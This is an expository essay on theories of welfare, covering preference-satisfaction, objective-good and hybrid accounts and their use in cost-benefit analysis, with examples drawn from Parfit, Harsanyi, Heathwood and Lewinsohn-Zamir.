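# Preference satisfaction, objective goods, and when a stated preference should be overridden

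## Welfare, preferences and willingness to pay

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers have long argued about what it consists in, and particularly about how much it depends on people getting what they want. In an example from Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Ron has pneumonia and asks for drug B because he believes it is the right drug. Drug A is the best treatment, and drug B does nothing against his kind of pneumonia, so if the doctor gives him B, Ron gets what he asked for but is no better off. Harsanyi used the example to distinguish what a person prefers from what he would prefer if he knew the facts.

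Hardly anyone disputes that verdict, but people disagree about the reason for it. Perhaps B was no good to Ron because his underlying desire was to get well and he had picked the wrong means. Or perhaps health is good for people whatever they want, and B did nothing for his health. Both explanations favor drug A, so in a hospital it makes little difference which is right. It matters more when a person knows all the facts and still prefers something that looks bad for him, or when a government must choose a policy for millions of people with little to go on except what they want and what they would pay for it.

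### Three kinds of theory

Welfare is a narrower notion than goodness. Giving money to charity may be morally good, and it may be good for the people who receive the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* observes that whether it was good for the giver is still an open question, and only that question is about the giver's welfare. Theories of welfare also leave aside most of what we would ordinarily call causes of a good or bad life. House fires make people worse off and clean water makes them better off, but they do so by causing something else, such as pain or health. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, uses these examples to explain that the philosophical question is what is good or bad for a person in itself.

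The usual way of sorting the answers comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who set it out in a short appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, distinguished three kinds of theory:

- Hedonism: the best life for a person is the happiest one.
- Preference-satisfaction accounts, which Parfit called desire-fulfilment theories: the best life for a person is the one that best fulfils his or her desires.
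- Objective-good accounts, which he called objective list theories: some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Knowledge and friendship are typical entries on the good side.

A preference here is a ranking of one option above another. Philosophers more often write about desires and economists about preferences, but for most purposes the difference doesn't matter. The word "satisfaction" is more likely to mislead, because it ordinarily refers to a feeling. Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that, on the standard version of the preference account, a desire is fulfilled if the desired state of affairs occurs. The person need not feel anything, or even find out. If a novelist wants her manuscript to survive and it does, her desire is fulfilled even if she dies believing that it burned.

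Suppose a man believes that his friends are fond of him, but they despise him and he never finds out. A simple hedonist will think he has lost nothing as long as the illusion holds, since his days are as pleasant as they would have been with real friends. On a preference account, he has lost something if he wanted real friends and not just the belief that he had them. On an objective account, he has lost something even if he never cared about friendship. As Parfit explained the difference, preference theorists think being deceived is bad for people because they do not want it, while objectivists think people do not want to be deceived because it is bad for them.

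Hedonism still has able defenders, but the argument over when to set a preference aside is mostly between other views. Hedonists treat preferences as a guide to happiness, so they have no reason in principle to follow a preference that guides badly.

### Benefit, and whether the benefit counts

Much confusion about bad preferences comes from running two questions together. Does satisfying a preference benefit the person who has it? And should that benefit count in a decision that affects other people? One can answer yes to the first and no to the second:

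A thief wants his neighbour's bicycle, takes it, and is better off for having it. The judge who orders him to return it need not weigh his gain against the neighbour's loss.

A voter may care about the survival of a forest that she will never visit, and gain nothing from its survival. Someone could accept this and still think that her view should carry weight in deciding what happens to the forest, simply because she is a citizen and this is her view.

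Whether the thief is better off and whether his gain counts should be treated as separate questions because they call for different kinds of evidence. The first depends on facts about him and on the right theory of welfare, while the second depends on what people owe one another, which no theory of welfare will settle. The same distinction applies to more alarming preferences, such as a sadist's. We can refuse to give them any weight without claiming that the sadist gains nothing from satisfying them.

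In *Implementing Cost-Benefit Analysis When Preferences Are Distorted* (2000), the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Eric Posner call a preference distorted when satisfying it does not make its holder better off. Ron's preference for drug B is distorted in this sense, but the thief's objectionable preference for the bicycle is not, because satisfying it would benefit him. Their list of likely distortions ranges from uninformed preferences to objectively bad ones.

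The definition implies rejecting the simplest preference account, on which welfare consists in the satisfaction of whatever preferences a person actually has. On that account, satisfying any preference is a benefit in itself, and a preference can leave its holder worse off only by interfering with his other preferences. It can't be distorted in any further sense. Anyone who thinks it can has moved towards an account based on either the preferences people would have under better conditions or things that are good for them regardless of what they prefer.

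The fact that a preference is distorted does not by itself give anyone the right to override it. Ron's doctor might know that B is useless and still be bound not to give him A without his consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends objective accounts by pointing out that a theory of welfare has no direct moral implications. Someone can think that some ways of life are far better than others for the people who live them and still hold, with John Stuart Mill on some readings, that nobody may interfere with a person's choice among them.

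### How economists came to rely on preferences

In 1871, William Stanley Jevons still understood utility as earlier utilitarians had, as the balance of pleasure over pain in a person's life, and he explained what people buy as an attempt to maximize that balance. Harsanyi dates the change from pleasure to preference to Vilfredo Pareto and above all to John Hicks in 1939. From then on, economists treated a utility function as a convenient mathematical representation of a person's preferences. If someone prefers tea to coffee, the function assigns tea the higher number, but that number need not measure pleasure.

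Harsanyi gives two reasons why defining welfare as preference satisfaction appealed to economists. It freed them from a psychology they had come to regard as outdated, in which people do everything for their own pleasure. It also let them work with something they could observe, because happiness is known by introspection, while preferences can be inferred from choices, at least if those choices reflect what people really prefer. Harsanyi thought they do not always, and Ron is one of his examples.

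He also had a philosophical argument against happiness, separate from any worry about measurement. People want to have actually accomplished something and to actually be loved by others, not merely to believe these things are true. They also want other people to be happy. A parent who makes sacrifices for a child mainly wants the child to be happy, and it would be absurd to describe this as an indirect way of seeking the parent's own happiness.

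The measurement argument was historically more influential, which is awkward because it began as a way to measure something other than preference satisfaction. A. C. Pigou, one of the founders of welfare economics, still believed in 1920 that welfare consisted of states of consciousness. Heathwood recounts that Pigou wanted to relate these states to money and saw that he could do so only indirectly, through people's desires. Later economists kept using desires as the measure but came to regard preference satisfaction as welfare itself. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, follows the philosopher L. W. Sumner's history of the subject and describes preference satisfaction as a proxy whose original purpose people forgot.

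That history does not refute the preference account. A theory can be true even if it first became popular because it was convenient, and Harsanyi's argument about real accomplishment does not depend on convenience. But the history does mean that economists' adoption of the account is not a reason to accept it. It also leaves room for a more modest position, on which economists use preferences as evidence of welfare without holding that welfare is preference satisfaction. This position assumes that people mostly look after their own interests and are fairly good judges of them. On this view, Ron's case is one where evidence that is usually reliable is misleading.

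Bronsteen and colleagues also tested how people without philosophical training judge a life. They wrote short biographies, including one of a painter called Richard, and varied one factor at a time: his happiness, whether he had ever wanted to be a painter, and how much he achieved. Respondents rated how well Richard's life had gone for him on a scale from one to seven. All three factors affected the ratings, and happiness had an especially strong effect, as it did in a second study that set the factors against one another. The researchers do not claim that a survey can decide what welfare is, but the results count against any suggestion that the preference account merely describes what everybody already thinks.

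### Stated and revealed preferences, and their price

Public decisions can draw on revealed or stated preferences. An observer infers a revealed preference from a choice, such as paying extra rent for a flat on a quiet street. A person reports a stated preference in a survey, vote, rating or request. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation from within the White House, advised agencies to use stated preferences when practical obstacles rule out revealed ones. The advice appears as an appendix to the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004). People's market choices provide little evidence of some values, such as the value they place on a wilderness they will never visit. To measure these, agencies ask hypothetical questions, a method that OMB describes in the guidance attached to the Bureau of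 Land Management's *Guidance on the Use of Stated Preference Methods* (2013).

Analysts want to express preferences as amounts of money. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to get a change or to prevent one. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take to go without a change or to put up with one. The two can differ widely for the same person and the same change, since what a person owns limits how much they can pay but not how much they might demand. The US environmental regulator, the EPA (2024), uses "willingness to pay" for both in its guidelines, which can hide the difference.

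Cost-benefit analysis ranks policies by the sum of such values. Give each person affected by a policy a number *v*, positive for someone who gains and negative for someone who loses. For *n* people the net benefit is

*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ

and the policy with the largest total comes first. Suppose a council is thinking of closing a street to through traffic. Ana would pay up to $500 for the closure and Ben up to $300. Carla, whose shop depends on passing cars, would need at least $600 to put up with it. The net benefit is 500 + 300 − 600 = $200.

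That $200 means a deal is possible. If Ana gave Carla $400 and Ben gave her $250, Carla would get $50 more than her minimum, Ana would be $100 better off and Ben would be $50 better off. This is the Kaldor-Hicks test: a policy passes if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. The test does not require anyone to pay, so if the council closes the street and no money changes hands, the policy still passes and Carla bears a loss that she values at $600. The stricter Pareto standard, which almost no real policy meets, approves a change only if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

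The compensation test arose from a dispute over whether economists may compare one person's gain with another's loss. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* traces it to a note that Nicholas Kaldor published in 1939. Roy Harrod had argued the year before that Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landlords, was a gain to the community only if everyone affected was treated as equal in some sense. Lionel Robbins thought that assumption was unwarranted, and Kaldor thought he could do without it. He argued that a change was an improvement if the gainers could more than compensate the losers, and that this could be judged without comparing a landlord's satisfaction with a labourer's.

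The result in the street example can also depend on which question the analyst asks Carla. Suppose she would need $900 to accept the closure but could afford to pay only $400 to stop it. Ana and Ben can raise $800 between them, so the closure fails if her loss is measured by WTA but passes by $400 if it is measured by WTP, even though her shop and her feelings about it are the same in both calculations. The Kaldor-Hicks test requires the $900 figure because it concerns how much compensation losers would need.

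Federal agencies in the United States use these sums officially to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* notes that such assessments have been required since 1993, and the Office of Management and Budget sets out the method in Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, the analysis was meant to identify the most efficient option while "ignoring distributional effects". A 2023 draft revision referred instead to the greatest social welfare and included distributional effects. The economist Kenkel objected that this required agencies to make value judgements they had no special competence to make. He imagined one policy worth $100 billion to the richest fifth of the population and another worth $25 billion to the poorest fifth. An agency that ranks the second above the first has decided that the transfer is worth a 75 per cent loss of efficiency,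 and he thought it should report the trade-off and leave that decision to others. In 2025 a new administration withdrew the revision and restored the 2003 text.

Kenkel is right that weighting the dollars requires a value judgement, but so does treating the unweighted total as a measure of welfare, because that assumes a dollar is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. He avoids this assumption by claiming only that the total measures efficiency, which he accepts is one goal among several. On this view, a high net benefit is something for decision-makers to consider, but it does not show whether people's lives will go better overall.

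### Two uses of "welfarist"

Welfarism is the view that only the welfare of individuals matters in judging outcomes. It does not specify what welfare is, so an objectivist who ranks policies by how much health, knowledge and friendship they bring into people's lives is a welfarist, and so is a hedonist who ranks them by happiness.

"Welfarist" is sometimes used more narrowly, for someone who counts every preference, whatever it is for. The two senses are easy to confuse because a long-standing defence of cost-benefit analysis joins them. According to *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Adler and Posner 1999), that defence rests on maximising a function that adds up "unweighted and unrestricted preferences". Adler and Posner reject the defence but still call cost-benefit analysis a welfarist decision procedure, a way of raising overall welfare that works when preferences are undistorted or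 when analysts can reconstruct what undistorted ones would have been. Their position is consistent only in the broad sense of the word. In that sense, an agency that ignored Ron's request for drug B because the drug would do him no good would be acting as a welfarist should.

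## Accounts on which getting what you want is good for you

The basic idea of the preference-satisfaction account is that it is good for people to get what they want and bad for them not to. Money and medicine are good for someone only to the extent that they help that person get what they want. The idea must be made more precise before anyone can test it, because people want many things, at different times and with different strengths, and many of these wants conflict.

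### When a desire counts, and when it is satisfied

Philosophers usually treat a desire as a desire that something be the case. *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* gives the example of a gardener who wants the tulips she planted to have survived the winter. Her life goes better if they did, and the more she wants this, the more she benefits. On the standard version of this view, she benefits even if she hasn't gone outside to look.

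Most versions count only what a person wants for its own sake. Heathwood describes a woman who wants snow in the mountains purely because she has planned a ski trip. If it snows after she has to cancel, the snow does her no good. The same rule excludes Ron's request for drug B, since he wanted the drug only as a way to recover. The rule may be too strict, though. A father may want his son to get top grades only for what they will lead to, and it still seems good for the father when his son gets them.

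Desires that change over time are also a problem for these accounts. A man might want for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday and then dread it when the day comes. It is hard to believe that he should jump just because he used to want to. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, counted a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it while getting the thing desired. This explains why a gadget from a late-night infomercial so often does its buyer no good, because he has stopped wanting it by the time it comes.

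The rule also means that nothing can benefit or harm people after they die, which Parfit thought defenders of the account should not accept. He imagined a parent whose mistakes ruin his children's lives, though he is in exile and never hears of it. If one of his strongest desires was to be a successful parent, his life has gone worse. Parfit thought it should make no difference if the ruin came after the parent's death, because death would only ensure that he never found out.

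The account also needs a measure of how much people want things, and a ranking alone does not supply one. If someone prefers orange juice to apple juice and apple juice to water, we still don't know how big the gaps are. Many economists measure the gaps using gambles, as *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (Barrett, 2025) explains. Suppose she is indifferent between apple juice for certain and a gamble that gives her a one-in-three chance of orange juice and water otherwise. Then the gap between orange juice and apple juice is twice the gap between apple juice and water. Many philosophers instead take strength to be a basic feature of desires.

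### Adding up satisfactions or ranking whole lives

On the version that Heathwood defended, the welfare in a life comes from addition:

welfare = total strength of satisfied desires − total strength of frustrated desires

Parfit called a theory summative if it judges how well a person's life goes by adding up the satisfaction of her individual preferences. A global theory counts only her preferences about her life as a whole, or about some part of it considered as a whole. The two can rank lives differently because a person may prefer a life that contains less total satisfaction.

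Parfit preferred the global version, mainly because of a case about addiction. Someone offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the injections are pleasant or painful, though the desire becomes painful if it goes unmet for an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, and the rest of your day stays as it was. You would rather not become an addict, and afterwards you would rather be cured, but these preferences are mild compared with the craving. On a summative theory, the injection improves your life because thousands of satisfied cravings outweigh your mild regret. Parfit found this implausible. On a global theory, the injection does not improve your life, because only your preference about being an addict counts.

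Parfit showed that the theory cannot be fixed by ignoring every desire a person would prefer not to have, because some of those desires matter. People in severe pain desperately want it to stop, and they would also prefer not to have that desire, since without it they would not be in pain. If their desire were ignored, the theory would imply that the pain was not bad for them.

Heathwood doubts that the addiction case makes sense as described. It is hard to imagine someone intensely wanting an injection, knowing they are getting it, still wanting it as it happens, and taking no pleasure in it. Parfit himself counts an experience as pleasant if the person wants it while having it. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, and supplies never run out, the "addict" resembles someone who craves coffee every morning and always gets it. This weakens the example considerably, but it will not satisfy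 anyone who thinks that creating a craving in order to satisfy it does not benefit a person, however pleasant the satisfaction is.

Parfit's other case offers a choice between fifty superb years and an endless life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If every day adds some value, a long enough drab life has the higher total. Heathwood responds by moving from one life to the other in small steps. Most people would accept a life twice as long at 95 per cent of the quality, and then make the same trade again. If each life is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. After about ninety steps, the quality is down to 1 per cent and the life lasts about 6 × 10²⁸ years. People's intuitions about a life of that length are weak evidence for either side.

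A global theory has its own problems. Small children, animals and people who live from day to day may have no preferences about their lives as a whole, yet their lives can go well or badly. It is also unclear which preferences are global, since this morning's injection is part of the addict's life and he can consider that part as a whole.

Both versions need a rule for comparing lives in which a person would want different things. In one of Parfit's examples, a man stays home to read *King Lear* and is glad all evening that he did, but he would have been just as glad to be at a party if he had gone. If we judge only by the preferences he ends up with, whichever evening he chooses turns out to be the better one. Parfit's solution was to judge each evening by the preferences the man would have in it, and ask which would give him more of what he most wanted.

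Heathwood accepts a surprising consequence of that rule. In one case, a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, plus a pill that will gradually make you want them all and stop missing your old life. The new life is better for you if it would satisfy more of the desires you would then have. Heathwood says he would still turn the offer down, and that doing so need not be irrational.

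### Why people accept the account

The main argument for these accounts is that what is good for a person should have some appeal to that person. The philosopher Peter Railton held that it must be connected to something the person would find at least a little attractive if rational and aware. This is often called the resonance requirement. Heathwood (2014) applies it to freedom. If a woman does not like freedom, want it or care about it, and it brings her nothing else she cares about, it is hard to see how having it improves her life.

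The requirement counts against giving people goods that will never interest them. It supports the standard preference account less than it first seems, because a person can also be unmoved when a desire is satisfied, as the gardener is if she never learns that her tulips survived. Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, noticed a tension between two reasons people like the account, that it ties welfare to what moves them and that it lets welfare depend on facts outside their minds. Railton's qualification also matters, because something that would attract me if I were rational and aware may not attract me now.

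A more practical argument is that people usually know their own affairs best. A stranger deciding whether a woman should move house or change jobs knows much less than she does about her family, her tastes and how she spends her days. This is a good reason to listen to her, but a hedonist has the same reason, since she probably also knows best what makes her happy. So the argument equally supports the more modest view that preferences are only evidence of welfare.

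The account also needs no list of goods. Older theories often recommended one kind of life, such as philosophical contemplation, while the preference account allows a monk and a racing driver both to live well for the same reason, that each gets what he wants. It can also explain why knowledge and friendship seem good for everyone, since almost everyone wants them. Defenders of objective goods can reply that a long enough list leaves room for the monk and the driver too. The two sides disagree most sharply about the rare person who really has no interest in friendship. Heathwood finds it at least as plausible that friendship would do this person no good as that it would benefit him.

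### Desires about strangers and distant events

Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit knowing. If satisfying any desire is a benefit, the cure makes Parfit's life go better, which he thought was plainly wrong.

Many sensible desires seem to have nothing to do with the welfare of the people who have them, a difficulty Barrett calls the scope problem. Someone may want the war in Ukraine to end even if peace would not otherwise benefit her. A few philosophers accept that peace would benefit her simply because she wanted it. Most look for a way to exclude such desires.

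Parfit proposed counting only desires about one's own life. This excludes the desire about the stranger but includes that of the man whose friends secretly despise him, because he wanted not to be deceived. The boundary is sometimes hard to find. If an avalanche kills the exiled parent's child, Parfit's proposal implies that this is not bad for the parent, who never hears of it. If the child cannot find work because of the education the parent chose, it implies that this is bad for the parent, who wanted to succeed as a parent. The parent might also say that he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well. Parfit answered that this is not really a desire about the parent's own life, which seems right but does not give us much of a test for which desires count.

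Mark Overvold had offered a sharper test in 1980. A desire counts toward my welfare only if what I want could not happen at a given time unless I existed then. The stranger could recover whether or not I existed, so his recovery does not count, nor does anything that happens after my death. But the test also excludes a football fan's desire that her team win. For some fans this matters as much as anything in their own lives, and Heathwood thinks it implausible that a victory does them no good. Barrett objects that the test also includes too much. I cannot do my duty unless I exist, so a desire to do it passes, and doing it counts as a benefit to me even when it requires a great sacrifice.

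Another proposal is that getting what you want benefits you only if you are aware of it. On Heathwood's version, the cure does not benefit Parfit because he never learns of it, whereas the fan benefits because she sees her team win. Forrester's *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* requires a person to be aware both that the thing has happened and that she wants it. These views imply that a husband who never finds out about his wife's affair has lost nothing. Many people preferred the preference account to hedonism partly because it implied that he had lost something. Heathwood accepts this closeness to hedonism, arguing that the best preference account and the best form of hedonism are the same theory once pleasure is understood in terms of desire.

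Barrett's own solution still counts the fan and the husband as benefiting. He points out that we can want the same thing for different people's sakes. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and she may reasonably resent him wanting it for his own. So a full description of a desire includes who wants something, what they want, how strongly they want it and for whose sake. On this view, something is good for me to the extent that I want it for my own sake. Most people who want a stranger cured want it for the stranger's sake, so they do not benefit from the cure. But a parent usually wants a child to do well partly for the parent's own sake, so the parent benefits when the child does well.

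This account may seem circular if wanting something for my own sake just means wanting it because it is good for me. Barrett replies that the two can differ. A parent can want a cheerful, villainous son to become a better man, for the son's sake, while admitting that the change would lower the son's welfare. This answers the objection, but the distinction is hard to apply from outside. If a passenger gives $50 towards the stranger's treatment, an observer cannot tell from the payment for whose sake she gave it.

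### The person who gives up her own good

Suppose a woman close to retirement gives nearly all her savings to famine relief. Nobody pressures her, she understands the consequences, and it is what she most wants to do. Most of us would say that she has made herself worse off to help others. Overvold argued that standard preference accounts are incompatible with this judgment. If a sacrifice has to be voluntary and informed, it is what the person most wants when she understands the consequences, and these accounts then seem to imply that it is best for her.

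The argument works well against a theory on which the best life for her is the one she most prefers. Heathwood argues that it works less well against a summative theory. The outcome she most prefers may still contain less satisfaction for her than another she could have chosen. Giving the money away satisfies her strongest desire, but for years afterwards she goes without travel, evenings out and house repairs, all of which she still wants. A defender of the account therefore faces an awkward choice, because global theories deal more easily with Parfit's addict and summative theories deal more easily with the donor.

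One could also exclude altruistic and moral desires. This would allow for self-sacrifice, but it would imply that devoted parents never benefit when their children thrive, at least where their concern is altruistic. Heathwood suggests a finer distinction, between what genuinely attracts a person and what she is merely disposed to pursue. Satisfying the donor's desire to give does not benefit her if she gives grudgingly, out of obligation, but it does if she is wholeheartedly committed to the cause, although she may still lose more than she gains. A similar test appears in *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare*, where a desire counts if and only if something about its object appeals to the person.

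Counting only desires that involve genuine attraction also offers a reply to the addiction case, since Parfit's daily injections don't seem to really appeal to the addict. This restriction doesn't resolve the stranger case by itself, because the stranger's recovery does appeal to the person who hopes for it. It also weakens the connection between welfare and choice that made preferences useful to economists. A grudging donor and an enthusiastic one may give the same amount, so an observer who sees only the donations would assign both the same value.

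### Wanting something that turns out badly

The most common objection to the account is that people want things that are bad for them. Many philosophers respond by counting only informed preferences, the ones people would have if they knew the facts. Heathwood instead counted people's actual desires. He argued that satisfying a mistaken desire can be good in itself but bad overall once we include its effects, because it frustrates other desires.

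His example is a thirsty person beside a polluted river. Call her Maya, and suppose she has three relevant desires, whose strengths we represent with invented numbers. She wants to quench her thirst within the hour, and tomorrow she will want to feel well and to go hiking. If she drinks from the river, she will be ill tomorrow.

| Desire | Strength | If she drinks | If she does not |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
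| To quench her thirst within the hour | 6 | +6 | −6 |
| To feel well tomorrow | 10 | −10 | +10 |
| To go hiking tomorrow | 3 | −3 | +3 |
| Total | | −7 | +7 |

Not drinking is better by 14, so the account gives the commonsense result that she shouldn't drink the water, using only desires she actually has or will have. Over the first hour alone, drinking is better by 12, and Heathwood thinks this is also right. Until the illness starts, the only difference drinking makes is that Maya isn't thirsty. He says the same about someone who wants to avoid the dentist's drill. Skipping the appointment is usually a mistake because of the toothache that follows, but if the patient were going to die straight afterwards whatever he did, he would be better off skipping it.

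This reply has the advantage of not requiring anyone to work out what a better-informed Maya would want. Information does not always remove a desire, since people sometimes go on craving a food after learning that they are allergic to it. The reply's verdict also depends on how bad the consequences are. If drinking meant only a mild stomach ache, which Maya wanted to avoid with a strength of 2, and she could still go hiking, drinking would be better for her overall.

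The same reasoning applies to a man who feels guilty about past crimes and punishes himself by taking a miserable job. He gets the job he wanted, but the job frustrates many of his other desires every working day. A harder case is someone whose only desire is to be badly off. If he is badly off, his desire is satisfied, which makes him well off, which frustrates the desire. The account seems to imply that he is badly off if and only if he is not.

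Heathwood's reply depends on the harm eventually frustrating something the person wants. John Rawls imagined a man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. Counting need not frustrate any of his other desires, and in this case Heathwood denies that the desire is defective. Or suppose that the river water slowly dulls Maya's mind instead of making her ill, and that she comes to want simpler things just as strongly and gets them. The sum could be as high as before. If she is still worse off, she must have lost something that was good for her whether or not she still wants it.

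## Accounts on which some things are good for you whether or not you want them

Objective-good accounts can explain why Maya would be worse off if the river water slowly dulled her mind. Understanding things is good for her, even if the water also takes away her wish for it. Her wishes and pleasures can still matter, since most objectivists count enjoyment among the things that are good for people, and many add the freedom to run one's own life. They deny only that her welfare depends entirely on what she wants or on how her life feels.

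The main argument for these accounts starts from why people want things. Someone who wants to become a teacher usually thinks teaching is worthwhile, and she might lose interest if she stopped thinking so. The law professor Lewinsohn-Zamir, in *The Objectivity of Well-Being and the Objectives of Property Law*, concluded that people want things because they are valuable, and that wanting things does not make them valuable. Her example is Bartleby, the copyist in Herman Melville's story, who refuses one task after another by saying "I would prefer not to" and finally refuses food in prison and dies. He never gives a reason, and readers find him baffling because a preference without one explains so little. Lewinsohn-Zamir allowed that a preference alone may be enough in small matters, such as choosing between apples and pears.

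A preference theorist can accept most of this. The teacher's reasons for wanting to teach probably concern her pupils, but that doesn't explain why teaching is good for her. Perhaps it is good for her because she wants it, even though that is not why she wants it. The argument is harder for the theorist to answer when a person's aim seems entirely worthless.

### Where the list comes from

The simplest objective account is a plain list of goods. The legal philosopher John Finnis named seven basic ones: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. He offered no proof that knowledge is good, because he thought it self-evident. Guy Fletcher, a more recent defender of lists, proposed achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Lewinsohn-Zamir drew on earlier writers to list autonomy and liberty, understanding, accomplishment,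 deep relationships and enjoyment.

Accomplishment can take many forms. One person may accomplish something through scholarship, another by farming and another by working for her community. But the goals have to be worthwhile. Lewinsohn-Zamir denied that a life spent gambling contains accomplishment, and the philosopher Joseph Raz held that even a successful gambler has a less successful life than a farmer who looks after his animals. Both would need to explain to a professional poker player why gambling is less worthwhile.

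Perfectionists try to derive the list instead of simply writing it down. Aristotle thought that people live best by fully developing the capacities that belong to human nature, above all reason, and concluded that the philosopher's life was best. In *Perfectionism*, Thomas Hurka kept this method but allowed for more kinds of good life. He held that some properties make humans human, and that a good life develops them to a high degree. For Hurka, one of these properties is rationality, which puts both knowledge and achievement on the list. Humans use reason to form beliefs, so knowledge is good, and they use it to act, so it is good to succeed at long and difficult projects.

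Perfectionists have to say which parts of human nature are good for us to develop. If they are the parts that set us apart from other animals, our talent for elaborate deceit seems to qualify, and nobody thinks people live better by perfecting that. Perfectionists also have trouble explaining why pain is bad. A headache is bad for someone even if it doesn't stop her from thinking, and its badness doesn't seem to have anything to do with reason.

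On hybrid accounts, something benefits a person only if it is objectively good and she also wants or enjoys it. In Raz's version, welfare is the wholehearted and successful pursuit of valuable activities. Parfit ended his appendix by suggesting that hedonists and objectivists might each have seen half of the truth.

### The man who counts blades of grass

Rawls imagined an intelligent man who earns a living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and on well-kept lawns. Rawls expected us to look for a neurosis first. If we found none, he thought, we would have to admit that counting grass was this man's good.

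Some preference theorists would not count the man's preference for counting grass if it were neurotic. Harsanyi thought that preferences arising from an inner compulsion, such as a neurotic's urge to wash his hands repeatedly, were spurious. So suppose that the man is under no compulsion, knows that nobody needs the totals, and enjoys himself. James Griffin replied that anyone who still made this his life's aim could not be fully informed. But the man is not missing any fact about grass. If he has made a mistake, it is about what is worth doing, and Lewinsohn-Zamir argued that anyone who corrects that kind of mistake is already applying an objective standard.

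The accounts differ over whether he would be better off doing mathematics for its own sake:

| What happens | Preference account | List that includes enjoyment | Strict hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| He counts grass and enjoys it | Good for him | Good for the enjoyment only | No benefit |
| He achieves a lot in mathematics but would rather be counting | Bad for him | Some benefit | No benefit |
| He comes to love mathematics as much as he loved counting | As good as counting | Better than counting | Better than counting |

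On a strict hybrid, pleasure in a worthless activity adds nothing to a life, so its defenders can also deny that a sadist gains from his pleasure. But this is hard to believe in the present case. If rain keeps the man indoors and he spends the afternoon bored in a waiting room, he seems to have lost something, and a strict hybrid implies that he hasn't. Defenders can avoid this by counting pleasure as one of the good things, but then they have to agree with the plain list about the first row.

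Most people probably think there is something sad about the grass counter's life, but they may not object to the counting itself. If he counted for half an hour a day and spent the rest of his time with his family, it would be a harmless hobby. The sad part is everything he goes without. This is easier to see in David Brink's example of a person who achieves the smallest handwriting in the world by neglecting her social and intellectual capacities. These judgments favor the objectivists, because neither person wants what they are missing. But they are weaker evidence if we are imagining, without realizing it, that these people are lonely, since hedonists can then explain them too.

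### Goods that leave a person cold

Plain lists have the most trouble meeting Railton's requirement that a person's good should have some appeal to that person. For example, a hermit's old friends might insist on visiting him every week, though he finds the visits neither pleasant nor interesting and would rather be alone. If friendship is good for people whether or not they want it, the visits seem to do him some good.

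Lewinsohn-Zamir replied that autonomy and enjoyment are also on the list, so the visits take something from the hermit as well as giving him something. That makes them less valuable, and perhaps bad for him overall, but the friendship still counts as good for him even though it means nothing to him. The philosopher L. W. Sumner held that no objective account can explain what makes a life go well for the person living it. Lewinsohn-Zamir answered that objectivists do count people's attitudes, and that Sumner defined "objective" so narrowly that even hybrid accounts came out as subjective. She was right that part of their dispute is about labels, but the hermit's case is still an objection to her view under either definition.

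Fletcher's answer is better because he chose goods that a person cannot have without caring about something. Nobody is indifferent to a real friend, so the hermit is getting unwanted visitors rather than unwanted friendship. The same reply does not work for knowledge, which Fletcher left off his list, since a student can know a great deal of Roman history and be bored by all of it.

Hybrid accounts can handle the hermit's case because they imply that he gets no benefit from a good he neither wants nor enjoys. They can still explain Maya's loss, because she used to understand difficult things and care about them, and now she does neither. They also give us a reason to teach people to appreciate good things instead of just providing those things. A child who is indifferent to books gains little from owning a hundred of them, but may gain a lot from a teacher who gets her interested.

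### Whether the list is arbitrary

One objection to any list of goods is that it may only reflect its author's tastes. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell saw no sound justification for an analyst to attribute his tastes to everyone else. Lewinsohn-Zamir conceded that objectivists have no single theory of what makes the things on their lists good for people, but she pointed out that lists drawn up by different people at different times are surprisingly similar. Hedonists face a version of the same objection, since their theory can be seen as a list with one item.

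The similarity between the lists is some evidence, but less than if their authors had worked independently, since many of them had read Aristotle and each other. Lewinsohn-Zamir did not try to show that her values were universal, because she was writing about the law of Western democracies and thought it enough that people there commonly accept them. That may be a good reason for a legislature to use her list, but it is an awkward defence of the list's objectivity, because it appeals to what people in those countries happen to value.

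T. M. Scanlon disliked the name "objective list" because it suggested something arbitrary and rigid, and preferred to speak of substantive goods. Harsanyi came to use the same expression. He had defined a person's true interests by what that person would prefer if he knew the facts, but he devoted the last part of his paper to "the substantive goods of human life" and discussed them together with people's basic desires. He had already described hunger and curiosity as basic drives, and he pointed out that people often eat because they are hungry, and ask questions because they are curious, without working out how much pleasure they will get.

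Basic desires could explain why lists of goods resemble one another. Nearly everyone gets hungry and curious, so food and knowledge will be on nearly everyone's list, and no philosopher needs to find their goodness self-evident. But a list made this way is still a preference account. If knowledge is good for people because they have a basic desire for it, then someone who really lacks the desire loses nothing by being ignorant, whereas an objectivist thinks this person misses out on something good.

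### What officials may do with it

People worry that officials who believe in objective goods will force them on everybody. Lewinsohn-Zamir gave the usual reply, that a theory of what is good for people is not a theory of who may enforce it. She added that autonomy is itself one of the goods, so overriding someone's choice about her own life always deprives her of something good.

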